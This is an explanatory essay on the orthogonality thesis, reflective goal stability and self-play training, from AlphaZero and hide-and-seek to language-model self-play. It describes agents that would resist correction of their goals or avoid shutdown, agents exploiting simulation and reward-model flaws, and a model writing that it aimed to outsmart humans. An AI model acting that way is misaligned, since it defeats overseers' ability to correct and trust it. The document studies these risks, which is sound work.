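The usual reply to the charge is that the thesis had a narrower purpose. According to one commenter on *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, it was meant to counter a view that was surprisingly popular at the time, that a smarter AI would necessarily be good because it would be smart enough to figure out what is right. Another commenter adds that Yudkowsky once held something like this view and dismissed the importance of alignment research because of it. *If Anyone Builds It* describes the purpose in much the same way, and warns that the thesis does not show how easy or hard it is to create an AI with a given objective.

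The weak form is enough to refute the claim that every superintelligence must be kind, because a single possible exception disproves it. But it doesn't show that superintelligence would be unkind by default. *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* accepts that the early arguments were valuable but argues that people moved too quickly from "other people are wrong" to "arguments for AI risk are right".

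The first commenter defended the inference with a story about a many-sided die. A player knows that the die is loaded and believes that only one symbol brings disaster. If she then learns that every symbol except one brings disaster, she should become much more worried, even though the sides are not equally likely. The author replied that building something picks out a small part of what is possible, and that earlier technology suggests people mostly build things that do what they want. By the end of the exchange, the commenter thought there was about a 50% chance that people had become more worried than the arguments justified.

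The die is a reasonable model for someone who knows nothing about how it is loaded. It becomes a worse model as people learn how engineers train AI systems and how those systems behave, because this is evidence about which sides are likely to come up.

Garfinkel's position is close to this. He does not think the traditional formulation of the orthogonality thesis is incorrect, and he says the same of instrumental convergence. He objects that the two together are not nearly enough to establish a high level of risk, although many presentations treated them as if they almost were.

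*Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, separates two claims. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which is about what a superintelligence could want in principle. The second is that, in practice, superintelligences built with current methods could end up with a huge variety of final goals that researchers would find hard to predict or shape. The second claim is much more useful to anyone deciding whether to build a superintelligence, but it needs evidence about current methods.

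| Version | What it licenses | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Weak form | Rejecting the view that a sufficiently intelligent agent must have good goals | That anyone could build an agent with a given goal, or is likely to |
| Strong form | Expecting that an agent with an odd but tractable goal need not be at a disadvantage because of it | That engineers can give an agent the goal they choose, or that odd goals are common |
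| Process orthogonality, for a given method | Expecting that builders who use the method can change an agent's goals without losing much ability, and the reverse | That other methods work the same way, or that the builders will choose good goals |
| No-correlation reading | Ignoring intelligence when guessing the goals of the agents people actually build | That most of those agents will have bad goals |

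## Arguments for the thesis and how much each one proves

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis rely mainly on five arguments, which support different versions of it. The easiest one to state proves the least.

### The size of the space of minds

The simplest argument is that so many minds are possible that nearly every goal must belong to at least one of them. Arbital gives the example of minds that each take a million binary digits to describe. There are 2 to the power of a million possible minds of this kind, a number more than 300,000 digits long. Only one of them has to want paperclips for the claim that none does to be false.

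This argument helps counter the common mistake of assuming that whatever seems worth wanting to us would seem so to anything intelligent. Bostrom illustrates the mistake with an example from Yudkowsky. Old science fiction magazines sometimes had covers showing a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. A giant insect with its own evolutionary history would have no reason to find her attractive, but the artists treated attractiveness as a property of the woman and forgot about the monster's mind.

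But a large number of candidates doesn't guarantee that any of them fits. There are infinitely many whole numbers, and none of them has two different factorizations into primes. The Arbital commenter who raised circular preferences uses this comparison to support his suspicion that some undiscovered theorem limits the goals of highly intelligent minds. Counting possible minds can't rule out such a theorem, or show that a mind that wants paperclips is intelligent. Alone, the argument supports only what Arbital calls an "ultraweak" claim, that some possible mind, however unintelligent, has the goal.

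### Facts without values

The second argument comes from Hume, who noticed that writers on morality often move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. For example, "It is sunny" does not imply "I ought to go outside" unless we add a premise like "sunshine is good for me". Hume concluded that nobody can derive values from facts alone.

Arbital's argument requires only the easier half of this, that people can work out facts without settling any question of value. If aliens paid people for paperclips, they would ask factual questions, such as "How many paperclips would this plan yield?" An agent could therefore answer the same questions, and carry out the best plan, without considering whether paperclips were worth making.

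On this account, a paperclip maximizer has no moral disagreement with anyone. If it takes a hospital apart for the steel, this is evidence that it expects to make more paperclips that way, but not evidence about whether hospitals matter. The argument would fail if some facts necessarily motivated everyone who understood them.

Hume's argument has a gap. No real agent has time to investigate everything, so it needs some ranking of what matters to decide which questions to study. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* raises the related objection that classical decision theory assumes an agent's knowledge and values are independent, whereas what an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive. This seems true of animals, but it doesn't show that their beliefs about the things they do study are less accurate. Hume's argument gives good support to the weak form of the thesis, but the strong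 form also requires that an odd goal can guide an agent's inquiries as well as a sensible one can.

### Odd goals and ordinary means

The third argument tries to show that an agent can be capable without valuing knowledge for its own sake. A critic might predict that a paperclip maximizer would be bad at physics because it has no curiosity and only wants to look at paperclips. Arbital replies that the critic must think studying electromagnetism would eventually lead to more paperclips. A sufficiently intelligent agent would know this too, so it would study electromagnetism. It doesn't need to love science if it can estimate how useful science is for making paperclips at least as well as the critic can. The same reasoning applies to gathering resources and pretending to be nice.

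Bostrom gives the usual measure of what information is worth to an agent, which is the expected result of the agent's best decision with the information minus the expected result of its best decision without it. In the standard models this is never negative, because an agent can always ignore what it has learned. Bostrom points out that real information also takes time and memory. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. Similarly, a machine whose only goal was to keep one light bulb on might have little use for physics. This affects which agents would have reason to become intelligent, but an intelligent agent could still have a modest goal.

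Philosophers have also challenged the claim that agents with different goals would seek similar means. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doubts that seeking power is one of them. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's reasoning needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and finds the two main kinds of account inadequate. These objections matter more to the claim that a superintelligence would be dangerous than to the orthogonality thesis. A paperclip maximizer can be as capable as an agent that seeks quite different means, provided it is equally good at recognising what would further its goal.

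The argument supports the strong form of the thesis for agents that are already excellent at judging how to achieve their goals, but it weakens as their judgement gets worse. An agent that can't foresee which research will be useful may do better with a built-in desire to explore than by estimating the value of every experiment. A paperclip maximizer could give itself this desire, but it would then have to keep the desire from displacing its goal of making paperclips.

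### Gandhi and the murder pill

An odd goal may not hinder everyday planning, but a very intelligent agent might reflect on the goal, decide it was silly and drop it. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence would probably reflect on its instrumental goals, since choosing those well is a mark of intelligence. He disagrees with Müller and Cannon about reflection on final goals.

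The argument from reflective stability is that an agent that reflects on its final goals, and could change them, would tend to keep them. Gandhi doesn't want anyone to be murdered, so he would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, because he would later commit murders. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* applies the same logic to a paperclip maximizer that is considering a switch to thumbtacks. Because it hasn't switched yet, it would compare the two goals by the number of paperclips that would result, and would probably reject thumbtacks. The idea goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* by Omohundro (2008), who thought that advanced AI systems would have certain tendencies unless their designers counteracted them.

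*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes the argument and finds that it works only for agents that evaluate the future in a particular way. The paper's agents can rewrite their own utility functions, which score each future step between 0 and 1. Each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is between 0 and 1.

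One type, which they call hedonistic, scores each future step with whatever utility function it will have by then. Such an agent can do no better than to install a function that always returns 1, which gives it the highest possible total:

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9, the total is 10. Everitt's group imagines a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in the text interface where it enters its moves and uses the bug to make this change. It then no longer cares whether it wins. A second type, the ignorant agent, doesn't foresee that changing itself will change its later actions. It is indifferent to such changes and might damage itself by accident.

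Only the type of agent that Everitt and colleagues call realistic behaves like Gandhi. It predicts what its altered self would do and scores the result with its present utility function. A realistic chess agent would leave the bug alone, because a future self that was content with any result would win fewer games. Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent that starts out planning perfectly in this way will change itself only in ways that are harmless by the standard of its original goal. If its designers had given it the wrong goal, it would also resist their attempts to correct that goal.

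The proof assumes that the outside world doesn't react to changes inside the agent. An agent may have a reason to change its goals if others can see and respond to them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions an agent that might change its goals so that it always honours contracts. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, a paperclip maximizer gives its programmers' desires equal weight with paperclips, because they would otherwise switch it off and it would make fewer paperclips. In both cases the agent changes its goals because doing so serves the old ones, not because it is intelligent enough to realise that they are pointless.

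*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) makes a more basic objection. It argues that an agent can abandon a goal without being instrumentally irrational. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day, and she doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, while she has the goal, and stops on the second, when she no longer has it. So there seems to be no time when she has a goal but fails to take the means to it.

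In an online discussion of the paper, a critic argued that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because at that moment she still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one without pressing it. The critic seems right if wanting a blue wall involves caring how the wall turns out. Southan answered that an agent could have a final goal without caring whether it is achieved, and that the paper doesn't predict that AIs will abandon their goals. The thesis can hold whoever is right, because it requires only that some possible agents keep an odd goal, and the realistic agents described by Everitt's group would do so.

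As a commenter on Arbital points out, the argument from reflective stability shows that agents would try to preserve their preferences, but not that they could become arbitrarily powerful while doing so. If every increase in intelligence risked corrupting the goal, a cautious paperclip maximizer might have to stay fairly unintelligent. The argument therefore removes one objection to the strong form of the thesis without establishing it.

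### An agent built from a formula

The last argument is the most direct. It describes an agent whose goal anyone can replace without touching the rest. The agent considers every available plan *p* and predicts how likely each outcome *o* would be if it carried out that plan. It then multiplies each probability by the score that a function *U* gives the outcome, and adds up the results:

expected value of *p* = Σ P(*o* | *p*) × *U*(*o*)

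Σ means "sum over all outcomes". The agent carries out the plan with the highest total. The formula allows *U* to be any function that assigns numbers to outcomes.

Suppose an agent runs a factory and has money for one of three plans. It makes these predictions:

| Plan | Possible outcomes | Expected paperclips | Expected patients cured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand the factory | 80%: 10 million paperclips; 20%: nothing | 8 million | 0 |
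| Turn it into a clinic | 90%: 1,000 patients cured; 10%: nothing | 0 | 900 |
| Do half of each | 50%: 6 million paperclips and 600 patients cured; 50%: 4 million and 400 | 5 million | 500 |

If *U* is the number of paperclips in millions, the plans score 8, 0 and 5, and the agent expands the factory. If *U* is the number of patients cured, they score 0, 900 and 500, and the agent opens the clinic. Its predictions are the same in both cases. A third function, giving one point for every million paperclips and one for every hundred patients cured, scores the plans 8, 9 and 10, so the agent does half of each.

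Armstrong says the thesis is trivially true for an agent built like this, since one could swap its utility function for another. His example is AIXI, the ideal agent that AIXI-tl approximates. AIXI works with any reward signal and, up to a finite constant, is more successful than any other agent of its kind. This is enough to refute the claim that every possible intelligence must come to value human life, because the formula works just as well with a *U* that ignores human life.

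### What the formula leaves out

No computer could run AIXI, and even much simpler agents can't consider every plan. If a plan has 20 steps with ten choices at each, there are 10²⁰ possible plans. A machine that checked a billion of them every second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all. Real agents need shortcuts, and a shortcut that works for one goal may be useless for another.

The formula also leaves out where the predictions come from. The example supplied the table, but a real agent would have to learn it, and an agent that had only ever made paperclips would probably know more about wire than about medicine. If someone replaced its *U* with the number of patients cured, its plans might be poor until it had studied medicine.

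The formula also takes *U* as given. To write even the paperclip version, an engineer would have to define a paperclip in terms of the machine's representation of the world. Armstrong explicitly sets such difficulties aside and limits this part of his argument to measurable goals. He also admits that many designs, including neural networks, have no separate utility function to replace.

Defenders of the strong form hope that realistic agents will be cut-down versions of the ideal ones. Arbital reports progress on formal agents that can reason about themselves and keep their goals, but as of early 2017 the computing time they needed was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. If a quantity grows as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, it has 309 digits when *n* is only 10. Arbital argues that anyone who denies the strong form must believe that researchers can make such agents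 efficient if their goal is to protect life but not if it is to make paperclips, and that nobody has found a reason to expect this difference.

That is a reasonable challenge, but the absence of a known obstacle is weak evidence when nobody knows how to build the efficient version for any goal. In the discussion under the Arbital entry, Paul Christiano says that the only robust argument for the thesis is that agents with unlimited computing power are probably orthogonal. He adds that this doesn't establish anything about efficiency, and that he wouldn't be 99% confident even in a version of the thesis that ignores efficiency. He could imagine that powerful agents with realistic resources can stably pursue only goals about their own inputs. If the thesis fails, human values seem to him more likely than paperclips to be a goal that such agents can't pursue, so he thinks most of the plausible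 ways for it to fail would be bad news.

### What a denier has to believe

Armstrong tries to extend the argument from ideal agents to real ones. Suppose something like AIXI had the goal *G* and set out to design a machine that could exist in our universe and pursue *G*. With unlimited intelligence, it would surely find an effective design if there was one, and that machine would be possible even though its designer is not.

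Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore say that this designer would fail for some goal *G*. Armstrong argues that they must also accept that a human society with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive to build an efficient agent with goal *G* would fail, and that no reinforcement learning or evolutionary pressure could produce such an agent. They must also accept that a well-resourced society that badly wanted to achieve *G* could not do so itself, a claim he thinks contradicts everything we know about human nature.

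His best example may be the Oracle, a superintelligent AI that only answers questions about the world. One could connect an Oracle to an AI of human ability that had goal *G*. The second AI would ask what each possible action would lead to and then choose the one that best served *G*, so together they would make a superintelligent agent with that goal. Anyone who denies the thesis seems forced to say that nobody could build an Oracle. The two machines split the expected-value formula, with the Oracle supplying the predictions and the second AI supplying *U*. The example should persuade anyone who thinks a general-purpose predictor is possible, but someone who thinks knowledge can't be separated from goals would reject the Oracle as well.

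Critics complain that Armstrong's argument, like his case against convergence, refutes only an extreme opposing view. Most of the items on his list follow from the claim that an agent with goal *G* is impossible, which few serious opponents make. Armstrong partly anticipates this complaint by considering a milder view he calls incompleteness, which says that no superintelligence designed by humans could have goals from certain large categories. He concedes that his argument works less well against this view, even though it would be enough to refute his version of the thesis. His challenge makes the weak form hard to deny but adds little to the case for the strong form, because a machine that took a million years to design might well be more complicated than its goal requires.

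### Brilliant minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5

One way to test these arguments is to check whether they would also prove something absurd, such as the claim, which Arbital considers, that brilliant minds could believe 2 + 2 = 5. The argument from the size of the space of minds supports this claim as well as it supports the claim that brilliant minds could want to make paperclips. Some possible mind presumably believes that 2 + 2 = 5, but that is no reason to think such a mind would be good at arithmetic or engineering.

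Hume's argument does better, depending on how one states it. One version is that every preference has some cause inside the mind, so a mind with different causes would have different preferences. This proves too much, because it is equally true of beliefs about arithmetic. The better version is that an agent's preferences can change without changing its predictions. The same isn't true of its arithmetic, since an agent that thought two boxes and two boxes made five would order the wrong amount of steel, whatever it wanted the steel for. The argument about ordinary means also survives the test, because an unusual goal need not lead to worse plans the way false arithmetic does.

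The argument from reflective stability doesn't extend to beliefs, although at first it seems to. An agent that believes the sky is green won't want to start believing that it is blue, because it thinks that would be an error. But the agent can also see that its belief might be wrong and that looking up would help settle the matter, so by its own standards it should check. A paperclip maximizer has no comparable reason to let an observation decide whether it should go on wanting paperclips. It is easier to see that the argument from construction doesn't extend to beliefs, because nobody knows of an otherwise effective design that lets its builder choose what 2 + 2 equals.

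Circular preferences are a harder test because they concern what an agent wants. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny for each swap it prefers. If it starts with B, a trader can sell it A, then C, then B again, leaving it three pennies poorer. The sheer number of possible minds is as good a reason to expect brilliant agents of this kind as to expect brilliant paperclip maximizers. The expected-value formula excludes them, because no three numbers can satisfy *U*(A) > *U*(B) > *U*(C) > *U*(A). It is unclear what the Gandhi argument implies about them, because an agent with circular preferences may have no settled way to decide whether removing the circle would be an improvement.

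The arguments from means, reflection and construction pass both tests, as does the better version of Hume's argument. But the second test also gives some support to the commenter who expected theorems that restrict goals, because the ban on circular preferences is a small theorem of that kind, at least for agents that follow the formula. That theorem allows both paperclips and kindness as goals, and nobody has found a similar one that rules out either.

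The weak form is well supported. The strong form has much less support, because the case for it rests mainly on agents that have unlimited computing power or are already excellent at judging means. All five arguments also start from an agent that already has a goal. A team that trains a network by reward could accept all five and still not know which goal the network would end up with, or whether it would have anything as well defined as a *U*.

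## How self-play training works and what it rewards

Self-play trains a network by reward, without showing it how people do a task. The training algorithm strengthens whatever helped the network beat a copy of itself or solve a problem it set itself. The main practical advantage is that the difficulty adjusts automatically. A beginner learns little from losing to a grandmaster or beating a small child, but a copy stays about as strong as the network as it improves. In the 1990s, a program called TD-Gammon used self-play to reach master level at backgammon.

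### AlphaZero step by step

The best-known self-play system is AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how one algorithm learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) from the rules alone. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. Each network began with random parameters, so it played almost randomly at first.

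The network takes in a position and outputs a list of probabilities, **p**, one for each possible move. It also outputs a single number, *v*, which estimates how the game will end for the player about to move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

AlphaZero runs a search before each move rather than simply playing the most probable one. The search simulates many possible continuations, favouring moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good positions so far and that it hasn't yet tried often. How often it tries each move gives a second list of probabilities, **π**. These are usually better than **p** because the search has looked ahead. If a natural-looking move turns out to lose a rook three moves later, the search tries it less often.

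AlphaZero chooses moves for both sides from **π** until the game ends. The rules then determine the outcome, *z*, which is −1, 0 or +1. Every position in the game is now a training example, with the search's probabilities and the final outcome as the correct answers. The training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network was from those answers:

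*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. The second is the negative sum, over all moves, of the search's probability for a move times the logarithm of the network's probability for it. This term shrinks as the network's probabilities get closer to the search's. The last term, where *c* is a constant, discourages large parameters, which makes the network less likely to memorise quirks of particular games.

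Suppose a position has three legal moves. The network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and predicts an outcome of 0.2, a slight advantage. The search returns probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the player goes on to win. Without its last term, the loss is 0.64 for the predicted outcome plus 1.19 for the moves, or 1.83. If training shifts the network's probabilities to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 and its prediction to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.84.

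The improved network then guides the next search, which finds better moves and so provides better training examples. In effect, the network keeps learning to choose directly the moves it previously needed a search to find.

After four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 world champion among chess programs, though it used 5,000 specialised chips to generate its games. The fully trained version won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the rest. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It also discovered the most common human openings without having seen a human game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game-playing method could be both general and strong.

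### Why the average reward stays at zero

Chess is a zero-sum game, which means that whatever one player gains, the other loses. If *R*₀ and *R*₁ are the two players' rewards, then

*R*₀ + *R*₁ = 0

When one network plays both sides, its average reward is therefore exactly zero, however well or badly it plays.

Suppose a network plays itself 100 times early in training. White wins 40 games, Black wins 30, and 30 end in draws, so White's total reward is +10 and Black's is −10. After much more training, the network plays itself another 100 times. White now wins 20 games, Black wins 10, and 70 end in draws. The totals are again +10 and −10, although the play may be far better. The improvement shows only when the new network plays the old one. If the new network wins 95 games and loses five, its average reward is +0.9.

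Training still works because it uses the differences between individual games, which don't show up in the average. The algorithm can reinforce the ways of playing that win.

The reward in such a game depends only on who won, so it carries no information about what people value. This is harmless in a program that can only move chess pieces, but it matters more if self-play can also produce abilities that are useful outside the game.

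### Hide-and-seek and skills nobody specified

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment showed how much agents can learn from a simple reward in a richer environment. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) placed two small teams of agents in a simulated space with walls, and with boxes and ramps that the agents could grab, move and lock in place. The hiders earned 1 when all of them were out of sight and lost 1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward. The hiders had time to prepare before the seekers could move. The only other reward was a penalty for straying too far from the play area, so agents earned nothing for touching a box or a ramp.

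At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them. Another 75 million games later, the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the shelter walls. The hiders took only 10 million more games to learn to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there.

The researchers expected the contest to end at this point. But after a total of 380 million games, the seekers discovered that they could bring a box to a locked ramp, use the ramp to climb onto the box, and ride the box to the shelter. This "box surfing" worked because the simulation let an agent move itself while standing on a box it was holding. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their shelter.

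The researchers didn't directly reward building forts or surfing. Training reinforced these strategies because they helped a team win, and each new strategy gave the other team a new problem to solve. The agents also exploited flaws in the simulated physics, much as the boat in the racing game exploited its scoring system. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to stop the surfing, and Baker's group concluded that reward alone can't show whether both teams are improving or have stagnated.

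The skills carried over only weakly to other tasks. The researchers retrained the hide-and-seek agents on five related tasks, such as remembering a starting position or placing boxes on marked spots. They did slightly better on three of the tasks than agents that had started from scratch or had learned by exploring, and had no overall advantage on the other two. The researchers' design of the world also strongly affected how many strategies the agents developed, with fewer appearing when the layout varied less from game to game. The researchers thought the agents were unlikely to get beyond the six stages in this world.

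### Self-play with language models

A board-game program that starts from random parameters learns only about its game. More recently, researchers have applied self-play to pretrained language models, which have already learned about many subjects from human text.

The method closest to AlphaZero is *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), in which one language model played both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a three-card form of poker) and a simple negotiation game. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move, but it received a reward only at the end of the game, of −1, 0 or +1. Because one role can have an advantage, such as moving first in tic-tac-toe, the method trains on the difference between a player's reward and the usual reward for that role. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its performance fell.

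Self-play training for 400 rounds raised the average score of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight tests of mathematics and other reasoning, although the training contained no problems from those tests. Training the model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised the score only to 39.7%. Self-play added only 2.0 points for a model that had already been trained to follow instructions, and 1.4 for one already trained to reason. This suggests that games may partly draw out abilities that a model has already acquired from human text.

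SPIRAL also provides a real example of flat reward. At three points in training, the model won 52.3%, 51.7% and 50.9% of its games against a version of itself from 16 rounds earlier. A model that trained against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from winning no games to winning 62.5%. But its reasoning improved less than the self-play model's, apparently because it had found weaknesses in that one opponent.

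*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the opponent with exercises that the model writes for itself. The model proposes a short Python program and an input, such as a program that doubles a number and the input 4. Python runs the program and records the output, 8. The same model then tries to work out one part from the others. It may have to predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or write a suitable program from several examples. Python checks the answer.

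The model earns 1 for a correct answer, with penalties for wrong or badly formatted ones. Its reward for proposing an exercise depends on *s*, the share of its own attempts at the exercise that succeed:

reward = 1 − *s*, or 0 if *s* is 0 or 1

An exercise earns a reward of 0.875 if the model solves it once in eight attempts, 0.5 if it solves it four times, and nothing if it always or never solves it. The formula therefore gives the highest reward for exercises that the model can only just solve, although Zhao's group describes it as favouring moderate difficulty.

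The researchers supplied no problems, only a trivial program that returns its input. The average score of a 7-billion-parameter model on coding and mathematics tests rose from 39.8 to 46.8, and that of a version specialised in code rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The code version scored 1.8 points higher than the best rival of the same size, which had trained on 57,000 selected problems. Most of the gain came from training the model to solve the exercises, and training it to propose better ones added only 1.4 points.

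During one of these runs, a model based on Meta's Llama wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao's group called this an "uh-oh moment" and said that such training still needs human oversight. One sentence is weak evidence of a lasting goal, and the model might have written it only because its task was to write hard puzzles.

Python can check a calculation but not whether an answer is helpful. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) extended self-play to ordinary requests, which often have no single correct answer. One model alternates between writing a request, as Challenger, and answering it several times, as Solver. A separate reward model, trained on preference data, scores the answers. The Solver gets a higher reward when scores are high and the Challenger when they are low, so the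 requests should get harder as the answers improve.

This contest can degenerate, because the Challenger could get low scores by writing gibberish. The researchers therefore penalized the model for drifting away from its original version. For a response *a* to a request *q*, the penalty is

β log [π(*a* | *q*) / π_ref(*a* | *q*)]

Here π is the probability that the current model gives the response, π_ref is the probability that the original model gives it, and β is a constant that sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a response ten times as probable, the penalty is about 2.3β.

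In some experiments the penalty wasn't enough. With one reward model, the Solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, even when that was clearly unhelpful. The researchers then had the original model rate each exchange for qualities such as clarity and usefulness, and added this rating to both roles' rewards. This meant the game was no longer zero-sum, but training became much more stable.

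The measured gains were modest. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with those of the original, a small version of Llama, and judged the trained model's better in 40.6% of comparisons. An identical copy would have won about a third, because ties count separately. Ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing set of instructions did about as well, at 40.9%. Adding self-play after that training raised the figure to 43.1%, though performance fell on some kinds of request.

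"Data-free" describes only the last stage of training. The Llama model had already learned from human text and from examples of following instructions, and the reward model also depended on human judgements. Even the questions a model writes for itself reflect its earlier training. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked several language models to write 1,000 questions each without any examples, and the models produced noticeably different ranges of questions.

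Yu's group surveyed existing studies and found that most concern subjects where a program can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics. An experiment with AI judges helps explain why. It tested nine models on 150 cases in which length, formatting or tone might mislead a judge. On average, the models chose the better answer 36% to 54% of the time without a list of criteria and 64% to 84% of the time with one. A model that trains itself against such a judge could learn to write longer or more confident answers instead of better ones.

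Yu's group also reports that gains can run out quickly. One mathematics model improved from 45.3 to 50.6 over three rounds of training on its own answers, but further rounds helped little or made it worse. Some of those answers were wrong, so the result doesn't show that self-play with a reliable checker would stall as soon.

### The case for learning from experience

Some researchers want to rely far less on human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton predict that AI systems will come to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Silver was the lead author of the AlphaZero paper, and Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Their argument covers both self-play and agents that learn from the real world.

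Silver and Sutton argue that developers have used, or will soon use, most of the human data that could improve a strong model. Imitation also can't supply a theorem or a technology that nobody has discovered. Human ratings have a similar limit, because a person who judges a plan before seeing its results may reject a good idea. They cite DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

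Outside mathematics, they propose "grounded" rewards, which come from measurements of the world. A language tutor might earn reward for its student's exam results, and a climate agent for lower levels of carbon dioxide. Because a single measurement would be a poor substitute for what a user wants, they suggest a second network that chooses and combines measurements. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjust the mixture when the user reports being satisfied or unhappy.

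Silver and Sutton think such adjustments could stop a paperclip maximizer before it used up the Earth's resources. This would require people to notice the problem in time and the agent to accept the correction. They don't explain how to ensure that the agent would accept it, and the work of Everitt's group suggests it might not, since an agent that plans well for its present goal would resist a change to that goal. Silver and Sutton do acknowledge that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", that agents acting alone for long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene, and that systems that depend less on human data might be harder to understand.

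Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London (Kahn, January 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*). Two of its investors, Huang and Lin, describe its goal as a "superlearner" that would discover all knowledge through its own experience, from basic movements to intellectual breakthroughs, without pretraining (*Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*). In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). In September it hired six people as "cofounders", four of whom had worked with Silver at DeepMind (Fortune, 2026). It doesn't appear to have published any technical results by then.

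### How closely training is tied to human goals

People can tie a system's training to their own goals by supplying the data, choosing the tasks, designing a reward that reflects what they want, or starting with a model already trained on human text. The table ranks the five systems from the loosest ties to the closest.

| System | Data added in training | Tasks | Reward | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
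| Hide-and-seek | None from people | A game in a world that researchers built | Whether seekers can see a hider | Random parameters |
| AlphaZero | None from people | Board games that people invented | Win, draw or loss | Random parameters |
| SPIRAL | None from people | Three games that researchers chose to exercise reasoning | Win, draw or loss | Pretrained language model |
| Absolute Zero | One trivial program | Exercises that the model writes, of three types that researchers chose | Correct answers, and exercises that are hard but solvable | Pretrained language model |
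| Language Self-Play | None from people | Requests that the model writes, following a prompt from researchers | Scores based on preferences and general quality | Pretrained model that follows instructions, with a penalty for drifting from it |

Hide-and-seek comes first, as the furthest from human goals, because its designers had no use for hiding, whereas AlphaZero's designers wanted a program that won at chess. SPIRAL comes after AlphaZero because its starting model is closer to human goals, although its reward is not. The order of SPIRAL and Absolute Zero is debatable. People chose SPIRAL's games, while in Absolute Zero the model writes its own exercises. But correct answers about code are useful to people, unlike winning at tic-tac-toe, so Absolute Zero seems slightly closer overall.

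Language Self-Play's rewards are the most closely tied to what people value, but they aren't always reliable. Its reward models are supposed to represent what people prefer, yet one of them gave high scores to unhelpful code. The penalty for drifting can preserve habits from earlier training, good or bad, that the reward model doesn't measure. Python can accurately check whether a program outputs 8, but that has little to do with what people value.

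The two systems that started from random parameters could do little outside their games, and the three with broader abilities started from human text. Ineffable's superlearner would have broad abilities without starting from human text, so any connection to human goals would have to come from the tasks, the reward or data that people added later.

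## The argument that self-play can produce capable, unaligned agents

Self-play can make a system very good at something without any reference to what people want. Several writers on AI safety think that it, or reinforcement learning more generally, could produce agents that are highly capable and pursue goals nobody asked for. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, comes closest to a full statement of the case. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replies to Silver and Sutton's plan for agents that learn mainly from experience. No published source seems to set out every step for self-play, so this version is a reconstruction:

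1. Self-play in rich environments can produce abilities that carry over to the real world.
2. What it rewards has little to do with human goals.
3. Agents trained this way acquire goals shaped by that reward, and they keep those goals outside the training environment.
4. Greater ability does not by itself correct the goals.
5. The makers fail to notice the goals or to repair them in time.

If all five are true, self-play can produce capable, unaligned agents.

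The orthogonality thesis bears only on premise 4. Its weak form implies that clever agents with bad goals are possible, which answers the objection that an agent clever enough to run a company would also see that it should treat people well. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be any less capable because of its goals, so its makers couldn't count on a bad goal to limit its abilities. Neither form shows that self-play would lead to such an agent.

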